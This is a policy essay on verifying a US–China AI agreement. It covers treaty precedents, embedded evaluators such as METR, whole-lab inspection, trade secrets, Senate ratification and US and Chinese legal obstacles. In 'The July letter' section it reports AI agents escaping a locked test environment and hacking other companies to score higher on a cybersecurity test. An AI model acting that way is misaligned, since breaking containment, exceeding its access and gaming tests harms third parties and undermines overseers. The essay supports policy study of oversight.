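Chemical companies faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors would have to visit commercial plants, because some ingredients of ink and pesticides can also be used to make mustard gas or nerve agents. Industry representatives advised the negotiators, helped shape the rules on confidential information and let governments hold trial inspections at working plants. In 1997 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty.

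The companies had good commercial reasons. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined it, and the association estimated that staying out could cost American firms up to $600 million a year in exports. Companies also did not want their industry linked to poison gas.

Between 1995 and 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention's ban. PhRMA, the American drug makers' trade association, opposed routine visits to plants that nobody suspected of violations. Its members worried that a visit could make the public think they were producing weapons, but their main argument concerned trade secrets. A company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and a visitor who took a few cells could grow more.

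In 1994 Russian officials inspected Pfizer sites in Connecticut and Indiana, under an arrangement that also sent American and British experts to Russian laboratories. The visits reportedly hardened the pharmaceutical industry's opposition to foreign inspections.

Several governments, including Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, held practice inspections at vaccine plants and other biological sites in the 1990s. They generally found that a well-prepared host could protect its commercial secrets through managed access. But the inspectors in these exercises were not trying to steal anything, so the results, though good evidence about honest visits, are weak evidence that managed access would protect secrets from a team that includes a rival's intelligence officers.

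When the United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, trade secrets were only one of its reasons. It doubted that visits would expose a hidden weapons program, and it wanted to shield its own biodefense work. That September, *The New York Times* revealed that this work included secret projects, and that in one of them the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The new Bush administration was also wary of multilateral treaties in general, and governments were still arguing over export controls, which China, Iran and others wanted to loosen. By then the draft largely let the host decide how much visitors would see on a routine visit. The drug companies probably did more to weaken the protocol than to cause its failure.

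AI developers, like the drug companies, have a product that is easy to copy. Even a very large model would fit on a portable drive. But governments could offer them the kind of incentive that won over the chemical companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries with certified AI regulation should be able to import the most advanced chips, and that companies should have to accept oversight before assembling large numbers of them. A developer would then lose more by refusing inspections than by accepting them.

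Chemical companies also had a decade to influence the rules. IFP recommends something similar for AI, a consortium in which industry and the US government's testing center, CAISI, would build and test verification technology together. Its projects would include a fully verifiable data center. Developers would be more likely to accept an inspector if their own engineers had spent a few years trying to break it.

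### What developers accept now

Developers have recently begun giving outsiders much deeper access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, study their most capable internal models for signs that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where METR explicitly marked a redaction.

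In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR staff this access. Six of them now work in its offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

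OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators (Huo 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). More may follow under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, one of the signatories, says companies pledged in the accord to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. When Anthropic took on the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator, it acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it (Anthropic 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*).

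METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major result of METR's new access, shows how much developers still hold back. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

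METR's arrangement is close to how an AI inspector would work. METR sees nearly everything and shares its conclusion, while the evidence stays with the developer. A developer that accepts this has already accepted the basic idea of an inspector that reports only a verdict. The weakness is also the same, since readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

### Why a chosen auditor is different

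A British parliamentary committee asked for that evidence in November 2026, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White added that the company accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to check.

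The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied by letter the same day. Byrne (2026) argued that Anthropic's reason for not publishing the information did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Britain is a close American ally, and the committee does not build AI models. If Anthropic hesitates to trust this committee with a report, the company would hardly welcome an inspector trusted by the Chinese government.

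The most important difference is that METR has no frontier model to improve with leaked information, whereas the Chinese government could pass a leaked training method to Chinese developers. Anthropic could also sue METR for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but it would have little hope of recovering its losses from a foreign state.

Anthropic also chose METR, and could presumably choose someone else. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff are too close to employees of AI companies. Huo reports similar doubts about the field's independence. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR is acceptable to Anthropic because Anthropic can remove it, but a rival government such as China's would never rely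 on an inspector that the host could remove at will.

Redaction causes a similar problem. A host might reasonably withhold an AI inspector's suspicious report, but the verifying party would treat the missing report as a failure to confirm compliance. Anthropic, by contrast, can redact METR's evidence without this penalty.

The developer's consent is also not enough, as a dispute over British testing showed in autumn 2026. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Later that month, news emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had reviewed them, which may explain Anthropic's decision. Stan (2026), in *White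 House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported the reason given as "Because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that officials wanted to ensure the systems were secure before sharing them with partners.

The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the *Telegraph*. But Washington had been willing to delay even an ally's safety tests, so it would examine a Chinese-trusted inspector far more carefully, whatever the company wanted.

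Anthropic's researchers can apparently keep working with embedded outside assessors in the building who can see what they are doing. If the assessors avoid serious leaks for a few years, a developer will find it harder to argue that inspection of any kind would ruin it.

### The July letter

Developers have also asked for international controls on AI. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, and later suggested that developers might have to pace their progress (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

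A week later, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including some from Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

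The letter asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that it called for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested this might reflect the companies' recent trouble with regulators. IFP notes that the request could cover many different policies.

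The request does not mention inspectors, so a company could endorse it and still refuse to let one in. But the signatories also explained that no company wants to slow down alone because each is under intense competitive pressure from the others. A developer worried about what its rivals are doing has something to gain from inspection if they are inspected too. Chemical companies had a similar interest in making sure foreign competitors followed the same rules.

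### Whole-lab inspection

The boldest proposal for using inspectors appeared eight days after the letter. The United States and China would each place human inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies, an arrangement AI Frontiers calls whole-lab inspection. The inspectors could walk through offices and data centers, examine equipment and question employees. They would also have read-only access to the company's internal records.

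The proposal relies mostly on monitoring that companies already do. It says most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of the jobs they run. Inspectors would be allowed to read these records and could direct the company's AI agents to search them for possible violations. They would see about as much as the company's head of information security but could not change anything.

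With that access, inspectors could enforce much more detailed rules than Daley's. To prevent AI systems from designing ever better successors without human control, they would first check whether the jobs using the most computing power were research into new capabilities. They could limit how long AI agents worked unsupervised and stop them from launching training runs. They could also restrict post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model particular skills, by measuring how much it improved the model or by allowing it only in approved fields such as medicine. Some data centers could be altered so they could run models but not train them.

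To find hidden projects, the two governments would check the declared chips against sales records, satellite images and electricity use. Such inspections could last for years while engineers developed less intrusive tools. If either country refused, the other could still slow it down with export controls or sabotage.

The proposal's great advantage is that it needs no new technology, including a machine that both governments trust. An inspector who reads the code and questions the programmer is hard to fool. But the proposal solves the verification problem by giving up on secrecy. Foreign officials would learn a company's methods and plans, and would remember them after the visit. They would also learn how the company protects its weights and which employees might be open to a bribe, which could make it easier to steal even the things that inspectors were not allowed to copy.

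### Would rivals steal the secrets anyway?

AI Frontiers answers that companies would lose little, because states can already steal these secrets. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government could bribe or threaten some of them, break into the network, or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. So if a country raced ahead in secret, its methods would leak to its rival anyway.

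There is some evidence for this. Belfield cites RAND's five security levels, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. In 2024 no AI company had reached even the third, so none could be confident of stopping criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Security may have improved since, but in 2026 IFP still wanted government agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft.

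But a secret is still worth more if a rival will probably steal it than if the rival is certain to receive it. Theft can fail, and victims can often stop it once they discover it. A thief may also copy files without understanding them, whereas an inspector can ask the people who wrote them to explain them. A company can sue over theft and its government can impose sanctions, but neither has an obvious remedy for information that inspectors obtained legally.

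The damage from a leak also depends on its timing. Suppose a laboratory makes one valuable discovery a month, and rivals would need a fixed time to match each one on their own. In the worst case, inspectors pass on every discovery as soon as it is made, and the laboratory loses its entire lead. A thief who breaks in once a year and copies everything takes less of the lead, because some of the discoveries are already old. The table shows how much of the lead the laboratory would lose to such a thief.

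| Time rivals need to match a discovery | Lost if the yearly break-in always succeeds | Lost if it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17% | 8% |
| 1 year | 54% | 27% |
| 3 years | 85% | 57% |

Someone trying to learn a developer's secrets could reasonably substitute occasional theft for inspection if the secrets last for years, but theft is a poor substitute if they last for months. Most training methods probably belong nearer the top of the table. A developer with many short-lived secrets would therefore lose much more to a continuous inspector than to an occasional thief.

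The argument from theft is stronger if a spy can stay unnoticed in the company's network for years or recruit a senior researcher, because the rival would then learn almost as much as an inspector would. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies, except perhaps the companies themselves, knows how common this is. If theft were as easy and complete as AI Frontiers suggests, American developers would have trouble keeping any lead in methods, though a lead in chips could hide that loss.

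The strength of the case also varies by company. A leading developer has more to lose than one that is catching up, and a Chinese company that already publishes its weights cannot claim they are secret. American developers would probably demand more protection than Chinese ones, sometimes by arguing that the US Constitution protects trade secrets as property.

AI developers have a strong objection to whole-lab inspection. Their objection is much weaker against an AI inspector that counts chip-hours, reads code inside the building and sends out one verdict a week, because a rival would receive almost none of what the company wants to protect. The company would still have to believe that the inspector could not leak, and no test has yet shown that it could keep secrets from a hostile state.

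Most of these secrets lose their value quickly, so negotiators could also agree to delay access to the inspector's records. The inspector would have to report its verdicts immediately, but experts checking its work could wait a year before reading the records. By then most of the methods in them would be out of date, though the host would still have to remove anything about its customers.

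## Could an inspection agreement win approval at home?

Even if an American president and the frontier developers wanted an inspection agreement with China, Congress and the courts would decide much of what it could require. China's leaders have no independent legislature to persuade, but they would need the cooperation of agencies whose job is to keep foreigners away from sensitive data.

### The American routes

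Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, describes several ways the United States can make a commitment to another country. They differ in who has to approve the commitment and what it can require of private companies.

| Route | Who approves it | What it can require of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present, and the president | Usually nothing until Congress passes a law |
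| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house, and the president | Whatever duties the law includes |
| President's own executive agreement | The president | Only what existing law already allows |
| Non-binding commitment | The president | Only what existing law already allows |

Some treaty provisions take effect as American law without further legislation. But lower courts have said that a treaty alone cannot authorize public spending, and have suggested that it cannot create crimes. An inspection system would need funding and penalties for companies that forged their logs, so the House of Representatives would have a vote even if the president submitted the agreement as a treaty.

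More than 90 percent of American international agreements are executive agreements, and the courts have never settled which ones must go to the Senate as treaties. For arms control, however, the U.S. Code requires either a treaty or new legislation for any commitment that limits the armed forces or their weapons "in a militarily significant manner". In 1972 Congress used ordinary legislation to approve the first limits on long-range missile launchers. Daley's agreement might fall outside this rule because it sets no cap, but the rule would probably cover a ban on large training runs that also bound the Pentagon.

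Ordinary legislation is somewhat easier to pass than a treaty. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and a majority in the House, whereas a treaty needs 67 Senate votes if all 100 senators are present.

A president acting alone could perhaps make companies submit the declarations but not admit the inspector. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the earlier example. No court ruled on whether the law allowed this, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reporting to an American agency is also a much smaller demand than admitting a machine that China trusts.

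The agreement would need frequent changes, because a fixed threshold becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. If every change needed another two-thirds vote, the agreement would soon be out of date. The Justice Department has concluded that Congress can authorize a president to make substantial changes even to an arms control treaty. Congress could therefore approve a procedure for lowering the threshold when it approves the agreement.

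### Four votes in the Senate

The Senate has voted on inspection in several forms.

| Treaty | Vote | Inspection on the other side's territory |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | 80–19 | None |
| Intermediate-range missiles, signed 1987 | 93–5 | Listed missile sites and a factory gate |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | 74–26 | Declared plants, and any other site on challenge |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | 48–51 | The site of a suspicious event, on request |

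In 1963 senators worried that the Soviet Union would violate the Limited Test Ban Treaty by testing in secret. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, replied that the long argument over inspectors had concerned underground tests, which the treaty did not cover (*Mr. Fulbright. The On-Site Inspections*, Congressional Record, 1963). He conceded that very small tests elsewhere might escape detection, but said they would not affect the balance of power. Time reported that three retired military chiefs had strong reservations. The Senate still approved the treaty comfortably after almost three weeks of debate, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

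The missile treaty did include inspectors, and the Senate approved it by an even larger margin, as the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reported. Secretary of State George Shultz told senators, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100% verification," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Way Clear for Final Senate Debate on INF Pact*. But he argued that the treaty's several layers of checks were effective enough. It helped that the Soviet Union was giving up more missiles, and that few senators could accuse Ronald Reagan of being soft on Moscow.

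The last major dispute was about interpretation. The Senate voted 72 to 27 to add a condition making its understanding of the treaty permanently binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*. Senators would probably want a similar condition in an AI agreement, since a later president could change the agreement's effect by redefining a "training run".

The chemical treaty was harder to pass. Republicans controlled the Senate, and Jesse Helms, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed it. Supporters and opponents agreed on 28 conditions and dropped five others that would have prevented ratification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. In the end, 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for the treaty. Senator Rod Grams had wanted a firm policy of refusing inspectors from states such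 as Iran because he suspected they would look for classified or business information (Congressional Record, 1997). A similar policy toward Chinese inspectors would make an AI agreement between the United States and China impossible.

The Senate voted on the comprehensive test ban before its supporters had secured enough Republican votes. Helms had held it up for two years. When Democrats threatened to block other business, the majority leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered a quick vote, and they accepted. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reports three days of hearings, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee. That committee had held 23 days of hearings on the missile treaty. When it became clear that the test ban would lose, 62 senators asked for a delay, but a small group of conservatives refused.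 Only four Republicans voted for the test ban.

Party politics and haste contributed to the defeat, but opponents also doubted that American warheads would stay reliable without tests. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories supported the treaty with safeguards but testified that the country was entering "uncharted waters". A president who wanted an AI agreement would need firmer support from the experts senators trust, probably including the intelligence agencies that would have to detect Chinese cheating.

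### How much verification is enough?

The Senate's votes on two arms control treaties in 1997 and 1999 are hard to explain by the quality of monitoring alone. The U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Chemical Weapons Convention while noting the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor it. Two years later, it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which provided for 321 monitoring stations and on-site inspections. Majority Leader Trent Lott explained the rejection by saying that respected senators had found the treaty unverifiable.

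These votes fit an argument that Nancy Gallagher makes in her history of nuclear verification and that Daley applies to AI. Experts can measure the limits of instruments and estimate the costs of evasion, but someone still has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept before calling verification "adequate". In the test-ban debates, both sides made genuine technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science. Opponents could assume that a cheat would have ideal rock and a perfectly built cavity to muffle the explosion. Supporters could stress how hard such a cavity was to build and what would happen to a government caught using it.

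Suppose an AI inspector had a 90 percent chance of detecting any undeclared run. A supporter could say that a government attempting three runs would have a one in a thousand chance of hiding them all. An opponent could reply that one hidden run might be enough, and that the inspector would miss it one time in ten. Measuring the detection rate more accurately would not settle this, because the two disagree about how much damage a single run could do.

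Technical improvement is still useful despite Gallagher's argument, because few senators would accept a 10 percent chance of detection and many more might accept 90 percent. But the argument does imply that negotiators should agree on a detection standard early, so that opponents can't raise it after each new test result. Daley suggests testing possible evasion methods under pre-agreed conditions, with disclosed funding and independent repetition. A panel with security clearances could study the most sensitive methods and publish only its conclusions. Opponents could still reject the panel's judgment, but they would have to respond to its evidence.

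### What Congress added to the chemical treaty

In the White House's *To the Senate of the United States* (1997), President Clinton promised to carry out the Senate's 28 conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention, while reserving his constitutional powers. Congress then took 18 months to pass the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The Senate's conditions and the law addressed many of the fears that an AI inspector would raise.

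The first protection is a warrant. The government must ask a plant's owner for permission to inspect, and the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can get an administrative warrant by showing that the treaty covers the plant and that inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

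That second standard could block managed access under Daley's agreement. The secretariat would request managed access when the inspector could not account for enough chip-hours, but missing records are not necessarily evidence of a crime. China might have better evidence from its own spies but refuse to show it to an American judge. Congress could avoid the problem by letting judges approve managed access under the easier administrative standard whenever unconfirmed chip-hours exceeded a fixed number.

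The law also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no such right. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the treaty's supporters feared other countries would copy this power and weaken the treaty. The provision is still in the U.S. Code. If the United States put the same clause in an AI agreement, Beijing would demand an equivalent, and the agreement would work only as long as neither government used its clause often.

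Inspectors may take chemical samples but may not send them to a laboratory outside the United States. A similar rule for AI would keep code, logs and model weights in the country, which would suit an inspector that works inside the data center and sends out only a verdict. The rule would be a bigger obstacle if China wanted to recheck suspicious records in China. The law also excludes research data from inspection unless the treaty requires access to it. An AI agreement would have to require access to some research data, because a training run is research.

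A company that loses a trade secret can sue the US government, which gives up its usual immunity from such claims. The company has to give a year's notice and present initial evidence that an inspector took or disclosed the secret without permission. The government must then disprove the claim. The court considers, among other factors, whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. That would be weak evidence in AI, because competitors often discover the same training method independently within months.

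The law also provides penalties for those responsible for a leak. If a foreign government knowingly helped an inspector leak American business secrets, the president must normally impose sanctions on it for at least five years. Under an agreement with China, such sanctions could punish a leak but would probably also end the agreement. The Senate's resolution also requires the United States to withhold half its yearly contribution to the inspection body if the body protects a leaker from prosecution. The resolution initially limited the yearly assessment to $25 million, with later adjustments for inflation, and half of that is a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer could lose.

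Inspectors did not visit American chemical companies until 2000, three years after the Senate vote. AI inspectors could not wait that long for legal authority, so Congress would have to pass the implementing law together with the agreement.

### A search that never ends

The chemical law is designed for inspectors who visit and then leave, and its warrants must state the latest time at which an inspection will end. An AI inspector would stay in the data center, and no American court seems to have ruled on anything quite like that.

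The Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override it. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries if the law limits their timing and scope. But in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such industries (liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. AI developers are much less regulated than gun dealers, so courts would probably require a warrant unless the developer consented.

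Government lawyers might argue that an inspector that reveals only whether a data center complies does not conduct a search. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a chemical test was not a search because it could show only whether a powder was cocaine. But federal agents already had the powder. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Court held that police conducted a search when they brought a drug-sniffing dog to a suspect's front door, because they had entered private property to gather evidence. An AI inspector would also enter private property, and it would have to read a great deal of lawful code to determine compliance.

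Continuous monitoring would strengthen the developer's case. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) required a warrant for a week of a phone's location records, partly because a long record reveals much about a person's life. A company has weaker privacy rights than a person, but years of job logs would reveal far more than one visit. Congress could limit the problem by authorizing warrants for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and requiring a judge to approve each renewal.

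Property law would apply to the equipment. *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) concerned a New York law that made landlords accept a cable company's wires and small boxes on their buildings. The Supreme Court held that even this minor permanent occupation was a taking, for which the Constitution requires compensation. It suggested that the answer might differ if the landlord owned the equipment. A host that bought the inspector's hardware would therefore have a weaker claim to compensation, and could more easily check the hardware for hidden transmitters.

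Trade secrets can count as property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court found that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing its secrets after promising to protect them. Developers would demand such a promise before admitting an inspector, which would make the government liable for a leak. But compensation only makes inspection more expensive. The rules on searches are the more serious obstacle, because a judge could stop an inspection that broke them.

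Consent would avoid most of these difficulties. The government could offer chips, power or contracts to developers that agreed to inspection. For chemical inspections, however, Congress barred the government from requiring anyone to give up constitutional rights in return for a contract or benefit. AI developers would probably ask for the same protection.

### Approval in Beijing

China's cabinet, the State Council, negotiates treaties and sends important ones to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which decides whether to ratify them. A 1990 law requires the committee's decision for any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law, as an inspection agreement probably would. The Communist Party's leaders settle the outcome beforehand, so the vote is unlikely to be an obstacle.

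China can still leave a treaty unratified for decades. It signed the comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1996 and later submitted it to the legislature, which has never approved it. The usual explanation is that Beijing is waiting for Washington to ratify first. By contrast, China and the United States finished ratifying the chemical weapons treaty on the same day, 25 April 1997. Beijing might want similar timing for an AI agreement so that it would not have to open its data centers while the Senate was still debating.

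The main argument would take place inside the Chinese government. The armed forces, the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator that questioned Nvidia about backdoors would all have reasons to object. Local governments and chipmakers might also fear that inspectors would expose idle data centers or disappointing chips. The nuclear test ban had similar opponents in the 1990s. Chinese weapons designers wanted more tests before a ban left them permanently behind the United States and Russia, and China kept testing until two months before it signed. Such disputes rarely become public, which makes it harder for American negotiators to know whose objections matter.

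Chinese law would give these agencies strong grounds for refusing access:

- The state-secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defense. It also tells agencies to protect data that becomes secret only when combined with other data, which could apply to a series of harmless-looking compute reports.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give locally stored data to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Exports of "important data" need a security assessment.
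- The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security. An engineer who helped a foreign inspector would want written protection from prosecution.

None of these laws makes inspection impossible, because China's leadership can authorize access or change the rules, as it did for American accounting inspectors. For more than a decade, China refused to let them examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing secrecy. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They could read some sensitive material but not take copies away.

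This precedent is encouraging because a large enough commercial threat persuaded Beijing to open financial records it had called secret. But those records reveal much less about military strength than a national computing cluster's job logs would, and China would be less willing to yield to a threat when its armed forces were involved.

### Public support

Americans broadly support slowing AI down to make it safer. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In an October 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed.

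These polls measure support for the aim, not for foreign inspection. A voter who wants AI to slow down might still object to a machine trusted by China in an American data center. Public support also does not ensure that the Senate will approve an arms agreement. In June 1999, a poll found that 82 percent of Americans wanted the Senate to approve the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which it rejected four months later. Public opinion could help a president persuade hesitant senators, but only if voters cared enough about the agreement to punish senators who voted against it.

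### Friedman's critique of Plan A

In July 2026, Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argued that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China deal, assumes away the hardest part, domestic politics. In the plan, an alarmed president quickly takes control of private laboratories and opens them to Chinese inspectors. Friedman objected that Congress controls the money, courts would hear the companies' claims, and states influence where data centers get their power. Friedman added that winning an election would not give a president the staff or legal authority to run such a system.

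Friedman made a similar point about China, whose government is good at building infrastructure and directing companies but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. Its leaders might understand the dangers of advanced AI and still prefer weaker AI that they control. In Plan A, each country therefore has the other's strengths. American companies obey orders as Chinese companies do, and Chinese agencies are as open as American ones.

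The two countries would also want different terms. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would appeal to Beijing but be difficult to defend in Washington. An agreement that preserved the American lead would be easier to defend in Washington but less appealing to Beijing. Inspection would not settle this disagreement, because it can only show whether a country is keeping its promises.

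*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments. One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even a loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present situation. The critic answered that the looseness would itself deter governments, because they would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite new vulnerability to a rival.

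The author conceded that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not believe that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to want one, the author argued, since the side that is falling behind gains most from an agreement. This is a reasonable answer about bargaining between governments, but it makes approval at home look harder, because both countries have to agree at the same time and legislators in the leading country would have the least reason to vote yes. The best moment for an agreement may be when neither side is confident of staying ahead. In 1963, Fulbright similarly suggested that the Soviet Union had accepted the test ban partly because its scientists believed they had roughly caught up.

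Friedman's criticism applies much less to Daley's agreement than to Plan A, which would cover about 99 percent of the world's AI computing. Friedman favors advance notifications between the two countries and managed access to declared civilian clusters, with concessions that either side could reverse and domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. A first agreement of this kind could begin with a few civilian data centers whose owners had consented. That would postpone the hardest constitutional questions and let both governments' security agencies examine a small arrangement before they had to accept a larger one.
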